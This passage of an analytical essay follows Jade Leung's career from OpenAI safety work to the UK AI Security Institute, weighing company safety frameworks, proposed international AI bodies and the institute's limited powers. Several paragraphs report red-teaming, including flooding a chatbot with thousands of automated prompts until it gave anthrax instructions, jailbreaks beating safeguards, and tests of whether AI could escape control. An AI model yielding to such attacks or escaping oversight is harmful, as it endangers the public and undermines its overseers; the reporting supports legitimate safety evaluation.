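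This is close to what Shevlane and colleagues recommended two months earlier. But the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies did not promise to delay or cancel a model that did badly. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, which is not central to either of Leung's papers.

Five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. The forum cannot compel its members to do anything, but in 2025 they agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement is the forum's closest match with the papers' proposals.

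OpenAI made its third promise in October 2023, after the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit. OpenAI described a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that it was still writing, which it published in December as its Preparedness Framework. The company would grade each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if safeguards kept every grade at medium or below, and would continue developing a model only if every grade was high or below.

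This is the closest of the three to the evaluation paper because it ties specific test results to decisions about both training and release. The company still set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, whereas Leung and her co-authors wanted outside experts involved and doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

No public document identifies Leung, or anyone else, as a drafter of these texts for OpenAI. Safety protocols were part of her job, so she could well have contributed. But seven companies and the US government jointly produced the White House commitments, and OpenAI published the full Preparedness Framework after she had left.

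### How well the promises have lasted

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had done so. In that sense, the idea in the evaluation paper went from a proposal to normal practice among large developers in about two and a half years.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some indication of that practice's quality. A panel of independent experts graded nine companies in six areas of safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On the institute's scale, an A is worth four points and a C two. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so harsh grades are not surprising, and they cover more than the written frameworks. Still, the ranking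 is useful for comparing companies because the panel judged them all in the same areas.

More troublingly, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Shevlane and colleagues had called avoiding the training of dangerous models the first line of defence, and a company that will not pause has largely given up that defence.

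OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category and said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a single company, which gains little by holding back while a rival goes ahead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all, which is roughly what the sceptic on the forum had feared.

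California's SB 53 partly fixes the problem. It also requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. They can still drop a promise, but they must publicly explain any significant change within 30 days.

### An atomic agency for AI

If rivalry makes companies abandon their promises, one response is to bind all of them at once, which would take an international agreement because they work in several countries. OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made such a proposal in May 2023. *Governance of superintelligence* said the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests, and the agency could restrict how they released their models. Smaller projects would be exempt. The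 three also suggested that the leading developers agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year.

Ho and colleagues gave the subject a more careful treatment in July. Leung signed neither text. The July paper proposes four bodies.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | Little existing research, and political pressure on experts |
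| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The IAEA and the civil aviation agency | Slow procedures, and states that refuse to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it with poorer countries | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to companies' models, and drawing safety staff away from them |

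The governance organisation is the one that resembles OpenAI's proposal, but Ho and colleagues were less confident about it than OpenAI's leaders were. They thought it could begin modestly, for example by asking states to report on their own compliance, as the Paris climate agreement does. Inspections of data centres would be much harder to negotiate, because states fear that others will cheat and that inspectors will learn their secrets. Governments have a treaty against biological weapons but have never agreed on how to verify compliance. AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide.

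They also considered how to persuade countries to join. States already refuse flights from places that do not meet international aviation standards, and they could refuse AI products from countries without adequate rules. Members might also receive access to advanced models or computing power. A small group of like-minded countries could agree on rules faster, though it might struggle to bring in the others. This is a serious drawback for AI because a group without either the United States or China would leave out many of the companies it most needs to cover.

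By late 2026, the scientific commission was the closest of the four proposed institutions to existing. One version is Bengio and colleagues, an international team of about a hundred experts whose report the British government publishes. Bengio also co-authored the evaluation paper and *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The United Nations decided in August 2025 to create a second version, a scientific panel of 40 members. Both can inform governments but cannot require anything of developers.

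National institutes now do some of the safety project's work, and in November 2024 they formed an international network to compare testing methods. The network is much looser than a joint laboratory with its own computing power. No organization on the scale of Gavi supplies poorer countries with advanced AI.

No equivalent of the IAEA exists for AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the many proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty that would come closer to one. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and the network of national institutes could order them to pause if the risks were unacceptable. Almost none of the institutes has that power even in its own country, and the governments with the most advanced AI companies would have to agree to grant it.

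## Why did she move to the UK government, and what did she do there?

In October 2023, Leung joined a small team that grew into the best funded of the national institutes. Earlier that year, Rishi Sunak's government had set up a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million to spend and made the technology investor Ian Hogarth its chair. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads.

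### A taskforce short of researchers

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce, had about 1,500 civil servants and one specialist in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to take the job. In a report the department published that September, Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Several large companies had already promised the taskforce early access to their models.

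He found hiring the hardest part of the job. Companies were paying machine learning researchers enormous sums, and could also offer prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's October report. He tracked progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from three in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure is crude, since ten beginners with a year each count as much as one veteran with ten, but it shows how little expertise the government started with.

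Hogarth announced on 30 October that the taskforce had recruited Leung and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. Sunak had said on 26 October that the taskforce's work would continue in a new AI Safety Institute, which he launched at the Bletchley Park summit at the start of November. Because the institute replaced the taskforce, Leung can have been a taskforce member for a few weeks at most.

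Leung probably became the institute's chief technology officer between February and May 2024, at least three months after she joined. Perrigo wrote in TIME that she quit OpenAI to take that post, but Hogarth welcomed her in the October report without naming a post. The earliest official document to use the title appears to be the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which lists her appointment among the things the institute had done since February. Buckley (2024), in *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary for the trade body techUK, dates that report to 20 May.

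### Her reason for moving

Leung took a large pay cut to join the UK government. She told Perrigo that the move was worth it for the chance to shape how AI is governed. She said the decisions should belong to "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", which by definition means making them outside the organisations that develop the models.

This is consistent with what she had signed at OpenAI, where she and her co-authors doubted that self-regulation would be enough. But a senior official almost a year into the job would be expected to say this about her own institute, and it is not evidence of how she felt about OpenAI when she left. She left before the company's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so that crisis cannot explain her departure.

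### Building the tests

According to Perrigo, her main task was to make the institute capable of advanced safety research. She recruited staff, and she designed and oversaw tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The institute was also working on more speculative tests of whether an AI system could escape its designers' control. All of these are dangerous capability evaluations, in the terms of the evaluation paper she had co-written.

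The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, when it published its first results, from tests of models already on the market. The models could supply some knowledge useful for both good and harm, but struggled in other areas. Even basic jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, defeated their safeguards. The institute also released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. This helps with one problem Leung and her co-authors raised in 2023, the shortage of outside auditors, because new auditors no longer have to build their own tools.

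By September 2024 the institute had completed only two pre-release tests, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leung told Perrigo that the institute was the "best single place" to have a model evaluated across a range of frontier risks. Two tests are not much support for that claim, though Perrigo also considered the institute the leading government body of its kind.

The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When the New York Times visited in May 2026, it had grown to about 100 employees and had £360 million of government money. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million that year. The newspaper watched the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused a direct request, so the team used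 an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. It tells companies what it finds, and they try to fix the problem and report back.

By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It had also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

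Leung's share of this work is hard to determine. The Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and with helping to build its research capability. But by May 2024 the institute also had three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, and a large staff did the testing in 2026.

### Access by agreement

Leung's 2023 papers recommended testing by outside experts and a regulator that could act on the results. Britain has gone a long way towards outside testing but has hardly started on the regulator. The institute's access is also incomplete, because companies do not tell it how they create and train their best models. This makes it hard for the institute to follow the evaluation paper's recommendation to look for danger during training.

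The institute still needs the companies' agreement to get access to their models. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. A developer could release a model even if the institute concluded that it was too dangerous to release.

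The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's rules. Three years earlier, Leung and her co-authors had asked for something similar on at least half of them, including independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release, controls on the use of models inside the company, a power to halt deployment, and protection for whistleblowers. Leung had told Perrigo that a public body should make the decisions. The institute can advise on them, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

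In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, so the companies' goodwill might not be enough to secure access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a senior official's explanation to Politico: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, five months after giving the institute access to the original Mythos. The request came to light two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

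Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. The administration could change its mind again, and 17 days is long enough for a fast-moving developer to release a model that the institute has never seen.

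A British law on access would only partly solve this. As the committee notes, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, similar to what Leung and her co-authors suggested for foreign developers. But if Britain required a company to share its model and the United States asked it not to, the company might launch later in Britain, or not at all.

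For now, the government mostly makes requests of AI companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in an October speech to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The day before, he had received a letter in which the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and said it saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

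Burnham also wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Experts inside a company could learn much more about how it trains its models. But he offered this as a principle for G20 talks, and it gives the institute no new power.

### Can it be independent?

Some of the institute's critics are more worried about its closeness to AI companies. Its staff include people from OpenAI and Google, and Leung came straight from OpenAI, whose models it tests. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. Some employees call their time there a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they may return to industry. Someone who hopes to work for a company later, or who needs its permission to test the next model, has a reason to be lenient with it. The institute also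 keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't easily check whether this happens.

Hogarth answers the charge about money by saying that he sold his Anthropic stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to be worth $900 billion before long, so selling cost him a great deal. The New York Times does not mention whether Leung had OpenAI shares to sell. Government rules on conflicts of interest and the usual rules on jobs that officials take after leaving applied to the taskforce's appointments from the start.

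The institute's published findings are stronger evidence of its independence, since it would hardly have told a newspaper how quickly it broke through ChatGPT's safeguards if it wanted to protect OpenAI. Hiring from industry can also be defended on practical grounds, because few people know how to test these models and most of those who do have worked at the companies that build them. Without such hires, the government would have been left with the one specialist its department had in June 2023.

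The objection that the institute lacks force is harder to answer. In his October speech, Narayan compared the institute's era with the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect child workers achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors, in 1833. He argued from this that laws need expert institutions to support them. That is true, but unlike the factory inspectors, the institute has no law to enforce.

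In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Part of the difficulty is that companies may cooperate because the institute cannot punish them, and they might show much less to a tester that could fine them or block their products. A separate regulator could hold those powers and ask the institute for technical advice, but companies would soon realise that anything they showed the institute might reach the regulator.

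Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think the institute has been highly effective, suggest that it rely less on early access. For example, it could help set requirements for private testing firms and do more research on how to verify what AI developers are doing. This would leave it less exposed to decisions made in Washington or San Francisco, but it would also move it away from the outside testing before release that the 2023 papers called for.

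### Later posts

Leung became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's adviser on AI in August 2025 and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) describes her job as helping Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects. Narayan later credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK. For about a year, she helped promote the AI industry while also working for the institute that tested its models.

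She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair, Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce (a different body from the one she had joined in 2023), and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.
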